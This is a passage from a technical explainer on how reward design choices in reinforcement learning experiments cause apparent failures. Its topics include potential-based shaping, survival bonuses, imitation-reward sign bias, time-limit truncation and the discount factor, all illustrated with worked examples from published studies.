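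A shaping reward that fails the two-route check may or may not have caused a failure. A reader can check by comparing how much the agent's learned policy and a policy that does the task properly each earn under the full shaped reward. If the learned policy earns more, the agent was right to prefer it, and the reward is at fault. If it earns less, the agent failed to maximize the reward it was trained on, so a change in the best policy cannot fully explain the failure.

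### Shaping as a starting guess

Many methods learn Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the return expected from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that keep their Q-values in a table. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values for every action in each state s.

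Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each of the first agent's updates. The second agent's initial values add the same quantity, because they raise its estimate for the next state by Φ(s′) and its estimate for the current state by Φ(s). The two agents' Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state.

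The agents therefore also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Most common rules do this, including ε-greedy selection, which usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one. In this setting, testing shaping against no shaping amounts to comparing two starting guesses for the Q-values. The equivalence covers Q-learning and related methods. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods, warns against assuming that the equivalence also holds for neural networks or arbitrary learning rules.

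### The potential where an episode ends

If an episode stops after N moves, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent ends up, and therefore on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the effect with a choice between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, entering the first earns 1000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. At γ = 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the state with no reward, as it does for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1).

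Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode stops. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping there. Removing the last shaping reward, as Grześ had suggested earlier, doesn't work because differences between the potentials of the states just before the end can cause the same problem.

The rule also applies to episodes cut off by a time limit if the agent learns as though nothing followed the cut-off. If the agent instead bootstraps from the last state, as though the episode continued, that state should keep its usual potential. Anyone checking a shaped experiment therefore needs to know how the code handles the last step, even if the formula in the paper is correct.

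### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to revise a potential as the agent learns. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that this can be safe if the shaping reward uses the potential at two different times:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

Here Φ_t is the potential when the agent leaves s, and Φ_{t+1} is the potential when it arrives in s′. The terms cancel as before because the potential used when the agent arrives in a state is used again when it leaves. The potentials must stay bounded, and in episodic tasks the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions.

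In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to build on this with dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). An expert supplies advice in any form, such as a reward of 1 for moving right or down, and the method learns a potential from it during training. This potential depends on the action as well as the state. They claimed that if the potential started at zero, the agent could simply take the action with the highest shaped Q-value and still learn the best policy.

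Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. The shaped and original Q-values are related by

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q_original(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a)

The difference is the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), not the initial one, so starting the potential at zero helps only at the first step. Because the current potential varies between actions, it can change which action looks best, so the agent has to add it back before choosing.

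The original experiments used only good advice, which sped up DPBA's learning and hid the error. Behboudian and colleagues gave the agent bad advice in a two-by-two grid, where the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. A method that preserves the best policy should still eventually find the shortest path. DPBA failed to find it even with more exploration, and the corrected version found it. But when the advice was good, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

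They then proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which does not change the reward. It lets the advice influence the choice of actions at first, then reduces that influence to zero. In their tests, PIES recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice. Deliberately bad advice is a useful test for any shaping method meant to preserve the best policy.

### Replay buffers, learned critics and normalization

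The theorems describe which policies are best, whatever algorithm searches for them. Modern systems add machinery that can break the assumptions or make the search harder. One example is the replay buffer, a store of past moves from which the agent keeps learning. With a fixed potential, an old move has the same shaping reward whenever the agent revisits it. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases for potentials that change:

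- If the code updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old value for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost.
- If it recomputes both with the current potential, the result is ordinary potential-based shaping at that moment. But the rewards change with every update of the potential, so the agent is learning a series of different shaped tasks.

When the shaping reward changes over time, a learned critic (a neural network that estimates values) has to fit values that keep changing, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not address whether it will succeed. If the potential is learned, it is not guaranteed to be zero in final states, so the code has to set it to zero there. If the potential depends on the agent's value estimates, the agent's internal state becomes part of the problem, and a guarantee for that larger problem does not apply to the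 original task.

Reward normalization can break the guarantee, depending on the operation. Dividing all rewards by the same positive constant preserves it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). This doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can in an episodic task, because that potential is not zero in final states. A survival bonus is a shift of this kind. If the divisor changes during training, the two terms that should cancel are divided by different numbers, so they no longer cancel exactly.

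Clipping can even change which policy is best. Suppose the potential in the three-step example is −10 for each step of distance from the goal, and the agent can also stand still. Without clipping, standing still at the start earns 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3 per step, or 30 in total after discounting, while going straight to the goal earns 30.81. If the code clips each reward to between −1 and 1, standing still earns 1 per step, or 10 in total, while going straight earns only 2.71. The best policy is then to stand still, even though the shaping formula is correct.

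### The same best policy, learned at a different speed

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning or a good result after a fixed amount of training. Wiewiora's equivalence means that a poor potential has the same effect as poor initial Q-values. Wiewiora cites work showing that when Q-values start too low, the time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Parr makes the same point about poor potentials, but notes that the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

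In theory, the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that with this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The agent could then recognize a mistake from the immediate reward alone.

Müller and Kudenko found that even this potential can fail in practice. They trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid. With initial Q-values of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. With initial values of 0, it converged quickly, though its performance took longer to settle.

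All the rewards in this task are zero or slightly negative. If Q-values start at 1, the estimate for any action drops once the agent tries it, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. If they start at −1, almost any action looks better than the untried ones after one try, and the agent may keep repeating a poor first choice. Someone who saw only these two runs could conclude that Q-learning can't learn to cross the grid even with perfect guidance.

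Because potentials and initial Q-values are interchangeable here, a designer can also correct the mismatch through the reward. The first update makes an action more attractive only if the action's shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which moves the shaping rewards to the correct side of this threshold. This is especially useful with neural networks, whose initial outputs are hard to control. Bahrpeyma notes that the shift improved learning in their experiments with neural networks, although in theory it should not change the best policy.

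The three-step example shows both the effect and a drawback. The potentials "minus the distance" and "3 minus the distance" express the same preferences, but the rewards look quite different:

| Potential before the goal | First step | Second step | Arrival, including the goal reward | Standing still at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 minus the distance | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

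Both potentials are zero at the goal, so both preserve the best policy. The first slightly rewards the agent for doing nothing. The second removes that reward but penalizes arrival, because the potential the agent has built up drops to zero at the goal. With the second potential, an agent whose Q-values start at zero will at first learn to avoid the goal. It will recover with enough training, but a short experiment might end before then.

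The size of the potential matters too. Müller and Kudenko showed that when potentials are positive and vary continuously, small improvements earn a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with potential 50 must increase its potential by more than about 0.5 in a single step to earn a positive shaping reward. Making the potential larger doesn't solve this, because the threshold grows with it.

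Forbes and colleagues found a similar drawback in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. Their bonus, random network distillation, rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Three earlier methods, including PIES, convert such a bonus into a form that preserves the best policy, but none of them beat the unconverted bonus. One of these methods lets the agent collect the bonus during the episode and subtracts the full amount at the last step, which in a long game may be thousands of moves later. ADOPS, which corrects the bonus only where it would mislead the agent, did beat the unconverted bonus. A poor result with one policy-preserving version of a bonus therefore doesn't show that preserving the best policy must slow learning.

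### Hindsight Experience Replay: distance as a reward

An experiment in *Hindsight Experience Replay* can look like evidence against dense rewards, which give informative feedback at every step. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that learns Q-values with one neural network and trains another to choose actions that the first rates highly.

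The basic reward was sparse. The arm received −1 on each step that left the object outside a small distance ε of the target, and 0 otherwise:

r = −1 if |g − o′| > ε, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the target and o′ is the object's position after the action. DDPG alone could not solve any of the tasks with this reward, because the object almost never reached the target by chance.

Hindsight experience replay (HER) addresses this by storing each episode a second time with a different target, such as the place where the object ended up. The episode counts as a success for that target, so the agent can learn from it. With HER and the same sparse reward, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

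Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on distance:

r = λ|g − o|^p − |g − o′|^p

where o is the object's position before the action, p is a power, and λ determines whether the earlier distance counts. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any of these rewards. The best of them was r = −|g − o′|², which has λ = 0 and p = 2. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object did not help either.

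With λ = 1, the formula resembles potential-based shaping. Let the potential be Φ = −|g − o|^p. The reward is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but the γ is missing. Parr notes that people sometimes skip the discount in practice. Doing so leaves an extra term:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The more important departure is that this reward replaced the task reward instead of being added to it. The part in square brackets contributes the same total to every policy, so with no task reward, the agent can influence only the extra term. At γ = 0.98, the value used in the experiments, this term is a penalty at every step of 0.02 times the distance raised to the power p.

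With λ = 0, the reward is Φ(s′), which is the same penalty at full size. The two versions therefore rank policies identically when p is the same, at least over an unlimited horizon. An unlimited horizon is a reasonable approximation here because the researchers applied the usual discount even to the last move of an episode and did not treat that move as final. Both versions add up distance over time, whereas the task score depended only on whether the object was close enough at the end.

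In the pushing task, the box had to be within 7 centimetres of the target to count as a success. If distances are in metres, the squared-distance reward is -0.0064 per step when the box is 8 centimetres away, which is a failure, and -0.0036 when it is 6 centimetres away, which is a success. These rewards differ by less than 0.003. Under the sparse reward, a step outside the permitted distance earns a full point less than a step inside it.

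Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one reason for the failure. They also suggest that the reward discourages exploration, because an arm that can't yet control the box will often push it the wrong way and lose reward. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

Clipping the critic's targets might also have hurt the λ = 1 version. The general training setup clipped them to between −50 and 0, which suits a reward that is never positive. But with λ = 1, moving the object closer earns a positive reward. If the researchers kept the same clipping for these runs, the critic couldn't have represented the value of a good policy. This can't explain the failures with λ = 0, where rewards are negative or zero.

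For DDPG with HER, the failure is a reward artifact as defined earlier, because the same method solved the tasks when only the reward was different. For DDPG without HER, the experiment leaves the question open. It failed with both kinds of reward, but the researchers don't report a run that kept the sparse reward and added proper potential-based shaping:

r = (sparse reward) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

HER could also use this reward, as long as the code recomputed both potentials whenever it changed the target. The best policy would be the same as under the sparse reward, but training might still fail to find it in a limited time. A push in the wrong direction would still lose reward immediately, so the arm could again learn to leave the box alone.

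The paper concludes only that simple dense rewards, shaped without knowledge of the particular task, did not work well. It adds that successful work on difficult manipulation tasks usually relied on more complicated rewards, and gives the example of a robot that learned to stack one brick on another using a cost function with five carefully weighted terms. A distance reward also solves the toy problem the paper uses to introduce HER, in which an agent turns one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time.

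## Checking constant per-step rewards and how episodes end

Many reward functions include a constant that the agent receives on every step, such as 1 for staying upright or −1 for each move. The constant looks harmless because it doesn't favour any action over another. As the previous section mentioned, it really is harmless if the episode never ends, because a constant c adds the same amount to the return of every policy:

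c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

This is also why reward centering, which the next section explains, can subtract the average reward in a task that never ends. If the episode ends after T steps, the constant adds only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return. That amount depends on T, which the agent's actions often affect. A positive constant then encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and a negative one encourages it to finish early.

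Suppose γ = 0.99. The agent can either stay alive forever or walk for ten steps and then collect a reward of 50 at a goal that ends the episode.

| Constant per step | Staying alive for ever | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 54.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 45.2 |
| −1 | −100 | 35.7 |

A constant reward of 1 per step makes avoiding the goal the best policy, although reaching it would be much better without the constant. Moving the goal closer wouldn't help, since even an agent standing next to it would give up 100 in per-step rewards to get 50. The goal reward has to be more than 100, whatever the distance.

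A negative constant can cause the opposite failure. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is 100 steps away, and a pit next to the agent ends the episode with no extra penalty. Going to the goal gives a return of 18.3 − 63.4 = −45.1, while jumping into the pit gives −1, so the agent jumps into the pit.

A reader can do the same calculation for a published experiment by dividing the constant per-step reward by 1 − γ and comparing the result with the reward from the task itself.

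### The survival bonus in walking tasks

A survival bonus is a positive constant reward for each step on which the episode has not ended. It is common in tasks where bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo learn to move forward. The standard rewards for the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid all include this bonus until the body falls.

The bonus caused trouble for augmented random search (ARS), a very simple method that Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) introduced and tested on these tasks in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. ARS uses a table of weights, not a neural network, to turn the body's measurements directly into motor commands. In each round, ARS picks several random changes to the weights, runs one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted, and moves the weights towards the versions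 that scored higher. Many researchers believed that such methods needed far more data than methods that explore by varying individual actions.

The Humanoid receives 5 points per step, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Earlier papers had used success thresholds of 2,500 or 5,280 points. Mania and colleagues considered both meaningless as tests of walking, since a Humanoid that stands still and topples forward at the end can score above 5,000. They set their own threshold at 6,000.

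With the bonus in place, ARS found policies that stood still for the whole episode. To discover walking, it would have had to try policies that fall early and lose most of the bonus. Mania and colleagues suggest that the bonus was probably meant to help policies that choose actions partly at random, because the randomness keeps the body moving even with the bonus. ARS policies have no such randomness, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training but still scored the finished policies with the standard reward.

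ARS then reached the target score on Hopper in about 2,000 episodes on average, compared with 8,640 for the best competing method in that comparison. On the Humanoid it needed about 143,000, compared with roughly 130,000. Its best Humanoid policy averaged 11,600 points, higher than any result the researchers had found in the literature.

This is good evidence that standing still was a reward artifact, but the size of the effect is unclear because the main results don't include matching runs with the bonus left in. On the Humanoid, ARS also failed unless it rescaled the body's measurements to comparable ranges. The figures for competing methods came from earlier papers, so the experiments don't show whether those methods would also have improved without the bonus. ARS was still weak on Walker2d, where it succeeded with only 20% of 100 random seeds. After a million steps it had reached 894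 points, compared with about 3,500 for PPO, and the survival bonus can't explain that gap.

Removing the bonus does not always help. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a similar two-legged walker in another simulator, PyBullet, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per time step. They used TD3, a successor to DDPG, and excluded the bonus from all test scores. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Without a bonus, the walker learned to fall forward, which presumably earned some reward for speed before the episode ended. With a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot and never took a step. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, standing for ever would earn a discounted total of 500 from that bonus.

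The same kind of bonus that trapped ARS therefore helped TD3, at least in moderation. Its effect on TD3 also depended on how the policy controlled the body. Reda and colleagues found that the policy got stuck more easily when it set target angles for the joints instead of forces, because a fixed set of angles is enough to hold a standing pose and collect the bonus. They had to start training from more varied positions to get past this. A comparison that gives every method the same bonus can thus favour one of them.

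### Imitation rewards that are always positive or always negative

A survival bonus can also enter an experiment without anyone deliberately adding it. This can happen in adversarial imitation learning, where the agent learns from recordings of an expert and receives no reward from the environment. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets more reward for moves with a higher D. Researchers commonly convert D into a reward with one of the formulas below.

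| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards are higher for more expert-like moves. But −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive, while the reward after an episode ends is implicitly zero. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode under −log(1 − D), whatever the expert did, and by ending it under log D.

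Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the problem with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half the steps on both routes, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D = 0 there. With −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the two returns are:

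- Expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- Looping agent: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

An agent that maximizes this reward will not copy the expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyzed a more general case, in which every expert action earns the same positive reward and every other action earns nothing. Looping forever just before the goal then gives at least as much return as finishing whenever the discount factor γ is about 0.618 or higher, a range that includes nearly every value researchers use.

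The sign of the reward can also make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned D = 0.5 for every move. The reward was therefore a constant 0.69 per step, which amounts to a survival bonus. The agent still reached about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded actions directly. Someone who saw only the score might have credited GAIL with learning from demonstrations, even though the agent had none to learn from.

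The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had people demonstrate two tasks for a simulated robot arm, reaching a block and pushing one block next to another. An agent rewarded with −log(1 − D) completely failed to learn from 600 demonstrations.

Their correction gives endings a learned reward. After the last real step, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. The discriminator judges this state as well, in both the expert's recordings and the agent's episodes. The return from the final step T becomes

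R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ)

where s_a is the absorbing state. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent dawdles, the absorbing state looks typical of the expert and pays well. In practice, the researchers let the agent learn the value of this state step by step, because inserting the closed formula made training much less stable.

With the correction, the arm quickly learned from the demonstrations. The published algorithm also uses log D − log(1 − D), so the comparison may have changed both the reward formula and the treatment of episode endings. Both changes concern how the reward is handled, so the arm's failure still looks like a reward artifact.

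The correction treats all endings alike, which causes difficulty if some of them are failures. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode even if the agent hasn't opened the red one first, and in DistShift, so does touching lava. They compared the absorbing-state method with what they call a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. These are the success rates:

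| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The results with an untrained discriminator again show the built-in bias. A constant penalty was enough for the agent to solve Empty every time without any demonstrations, because it could stop the penalty only by reaching the goal. The neutral reward did best overall, but each figure comes from 60 episodes across three training runs, so its lead over the always-negative reward in GoToDoor is just two or three episodes. The absorbing-state method may also have done worse because Jena and colleagues rebuilt it around PPO, which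 can't reuse old data as the original did.

The neutral reward does not work best in every task. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li (2021) tested walking tasks using PPO and five demonstrations. The always-positive reward reached the expert's level on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, while the neutral and always-negative rewards scored about zero. Kostrikov and colleagues had given a likely reason. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots the agent's clumsy moves, so a neutral reward is mostly negative, and the agent learns to fall over because that ends the episode and stops the penalties.

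HalfCheetah, another MuJoCo task, is a useful control because only the time limit ends its episodes. All eight reward formulas that Wang and Li tried there scored about 1.1, on a scale where 1 matches the expert. The choice of formula did not matter when the agent could not end the episode, as the arithmetic at the start of this section predicts.

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than others had thought. That conclusion depends heavily on tasks where staying upright is much of what the expert does, so the bias helps. A positive reward can also be too high for poor actions. The formula e^D, which gives at least 1 to even the least expert-like action, failed on Ant and did poorly on Walker2d, while D itself, which can fall to zero, did well on both. Results also depend on the learning algorithm. On a different two-legged walker, the neutral reward did poorly with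 PPO and very well with TD3. A failure of adversarial imitation with one of these formulas is therefore weak evidence against the method until someone has tried another formula.

### When a time limit looks like an ending

So far, every episode has ended because of something the agent did. Training programs also stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent starts afresh more often and meets more varied situations. Termination means that the task is over, while truncation means that the time limit cut the episode off. An agent that bootstraps has to treat them differently, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain. If a move earns r and leads to state s′, the target for the value of the state the agent has just left is

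y = r, if the task has ended

y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when the time limit cuts the episode off

A common mistake is to use y = r at the time limit as well. Suppose an agent balances on one spot, earns 1 per step and could continue forever. At γ = 0.99, its position is worth 100. If the program stops it every 200 steps and records an ending, one update in 200 has a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99V, where V is the estimated value of the position. The estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V, at about 67. If the agent could also quit and collect 80, it would quit, although carrying on is worth 100.

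Pardo and colleagues first showed the effect in a grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as an ending always headed for the nearest goal. With the correct update, it learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere in the grid, even from cells too far away to reach it within one episode.

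They then corrected PPO in the same way. The corrected version, trained on Hopper in 200-step episodes, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a separate comparison using 300-step training episodes, it clearly beat standard PPO on both Hopper and Walker2d. Standard PPO's difficulty with hopping indefinitely was therefore at least partly an artifact of how the code recorded the time limit. Reda and colleagues later found that the same correction helped TD3, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the time limit more often.

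The error had also affected a finding about replay buffers. In 2017, Zhang and Sutton reported that a large buffer of past moves can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in one of the original grid worlds, with episodes of up to 200 steps, and then changed only the update at the time limit. Learning became much faster, and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. They attribute the slowdown to false endings in the buffer, which go out of date because the agent reaches the time limit more or less often as its behaviour changes. At least in that grid, slow learning came mostly from how time limits were handled, not from the size of the buffer.

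The correction is wrong if the time limit is part of the task. A sprinter who has to cover as much ground as possible in ten seconds should ignore what happens after that. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend using y = r at the limit and telling the agent how much time is left. Without that information, two moments that look the same to the agent can have very different values. In their example, a jump earns a reward of 1 but leads to a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't learn it.

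Across 19 control tasks where the time limit was part of the task, giving PPO the remaining time as an input improved its performance and stability. The difference was greatest at γ = 1, where PPO often failed badly without this input. On Hopper, it sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus. With the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop forward and lunge just before time ran out.

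Anyone reading an older experiment needs to know which kind of ending the code recorded. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard software for such tasks, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports them as separate signals. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race. If the last lap ends in termination, the agent can cross the line in a way that would cause a crash a moment later, whereas truncation teaches it to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower. The separate signals help only if the learning algorithm uses them, and code that merges them into a single "episode over" signal reintroduces the old error.

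### Choosing what an ending is worth

Setting the value after a true ending to zero is also a choice. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, propose treating this value as a tunable setting. In deterministic tasks where every step gives the same positive reward r, longer episodes have a higher undiscounted total. The discounted return ranks episodes the same way if the ending's value is below r/(1 − γ), and in reverse if it is above. For r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 100, the same figure that the goal had to exceed in the opening example. For r = −1, the threshold is −100; a higher ending value encourages the agent to finish, while a lower one makes it stay in the episode for ever.

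They also give an example in which the agent can either finish or keep moving between two states. At γ = 0.99, each round trip gives a reward of −1 on the way out and 0.99 on the way back. Without discounting, the loop's total falls by 0.01 per trip without limit, while finishing gives a total of −2. But the discounted return is −1 for looping and −1.99 for finishing, so the agent loops. Giving the ending a value of 2/γ, or about 2.02, raises the discounted return for finishing to −0.01, so the agent finishes.

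Yin and colleagues use this example to argue that raising γ can't always solve the problem. But the reward for the way back equals γ, so it changes whenever γ does. If that reward stayed at 0.99, raising γ to 0.999 would be enough to make finishing the better choice. The example does show that the value of an ending can determine which policy is best, so anyone comparing methods should report that value along with the discount.

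An ending can have even more influence when it is the only source of reward. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied robots that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. A stop ends the episode with a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. In one test, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method, RLIF, learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground and never landing, which earns 0, the same as landing gently.

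The remedy adds a penalty for departing from a prior policy, meaning a rough policy that the robot already has, usually from imitating demonstrations. At each step, the objective becomes

−φ(s, a) − ω D_KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

where φ is the probability of a stop, D_KL measures how far the new policy π departs from the prior policy π₀, and ω sets the weight of that penalty. With this objective, the lander avoided the stops and landed. RLIF also performed well when the supervisor stopped the lander for a wider range of mistakes, so its failure to land was not a general limit of learning from stops.

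Pronovost and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. They trained a prior policy only on the emergency stops, so it contained no other information about the task. It succeeded almost half the time, and further training with the new objective barely changed its success rate. The penalty helped only when the prior policy contained information about landing that the emergency stops did not provide.

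## Checking the discount factor and lambda

After checking how episodes end, a reader should find out how much a late reward counted during training. This depends on the discount factor γ, which is part of the return that the agent maximizes, and on λ, which affects how PPO and related methods estimate advantages. Even when γ is 1, λ can shrink the influence of a late reward.

### The effective horizon

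A reward k steps from now has weight γᵏ. These weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight, but the weight of each reward soon becomes negligible as the delay grows. At γ = 0.95, 1 point now counts for more than 150 points a hundred steps later, so if an agent never learns to wait for the 150 points, that is not evidence against its learning method.

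### What the discount is for

In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish two uses of the discount factor γ. Sometimes the discount is part of the task, because money may be worth less next year, or because the task may have a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step for reasons outside the agent's control. Changing γ then changes what the agent should do. More often, the task has no discount, and researchers add one to help the algorithm, which makes γ a setting like the learning rate. The added discount keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, makes bootstrapped updates converge and reduces the noise in the estimates.

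An added discount can still change the best policy. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) gives an example in which an agent can go left and earn 0.5 on each of two steps, or go right and earn 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, but its discounted return is 2γ, while going left returns 0.5 + 0.5γ, so the agent goes right only if γ is above 1/3. Every finite environment has such a threshold. Above it, the best discounted policy also earns the highest total over a fixed number of steps, or the highest average reward if the task never ends.

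Tessler and Mannor tried a range of discounts on Hopper, the one-legged walker, and scored every policy on its undiscounted total reward. The best results came at a γ of about 0.99. Lower values made the agent too short-sighted, and higher values made learning unstable, although in theory a researcher could set γ very close to 1. They then kept each discount the same but trained the agent on a substitute reward, learned so that episodes with higher undiscounted totals would also have higher discounted returns. This improved the results at every discount in the short-sighted range, including 0.99, so part of the shortfall in that range was a reward artifact.

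The substitute reward did not fix the instability at discount factors above 0.99. Tessler and Mannor note that augmented random search, which compares whole episodes and learns no value function, can maximize the undiscounted total without this problem. The instability therefore seems to come from learning values over long horizons rather than from the undiscounted objective.

### When a lower discount gives a better policy

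In Tetris, a cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor γ is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer trained a Tetris player by approximate value iteration, which repeatedly updates value estimates based on a limited set of board features. The player cleared about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and just over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, though the score still counted every line equally. The best earlier results from similar methods were about 6,000 lines.

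To explain the improvement, Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into two parts. Let γ be the task's own discount, β the lower one used for training, and R the largest reward. Solving the problem for the wrong discount costs at most

(γ − β)R / [(1 − β)(1 − γ)]

and errors in the value estimates cost at most

2βεR / (1 − β)³

where ε is the error of a single update as a fraction of the largest possible return. Lowering β raises the first bound and reduces the second, often by more. In their example, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and R = 10, the two bounds add up to 180 at β = 0.9 but only 70 at β = 0.8.

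They warn that these bounds can greatly overstate the real error when the discount factor is near 1, so the argument does not fully explain the result. Their other explanation is that Tetris gives rewards only occasionally, while the estimates pick up errors at every step, so a lower discount factor removes more of the error than of the true value.

A lower discount also acts as a guard against overfitting. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the standard bootstrapped update. They proved that lowering the discount from γₑ to γ has the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large value estimates:

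(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × V(s)²

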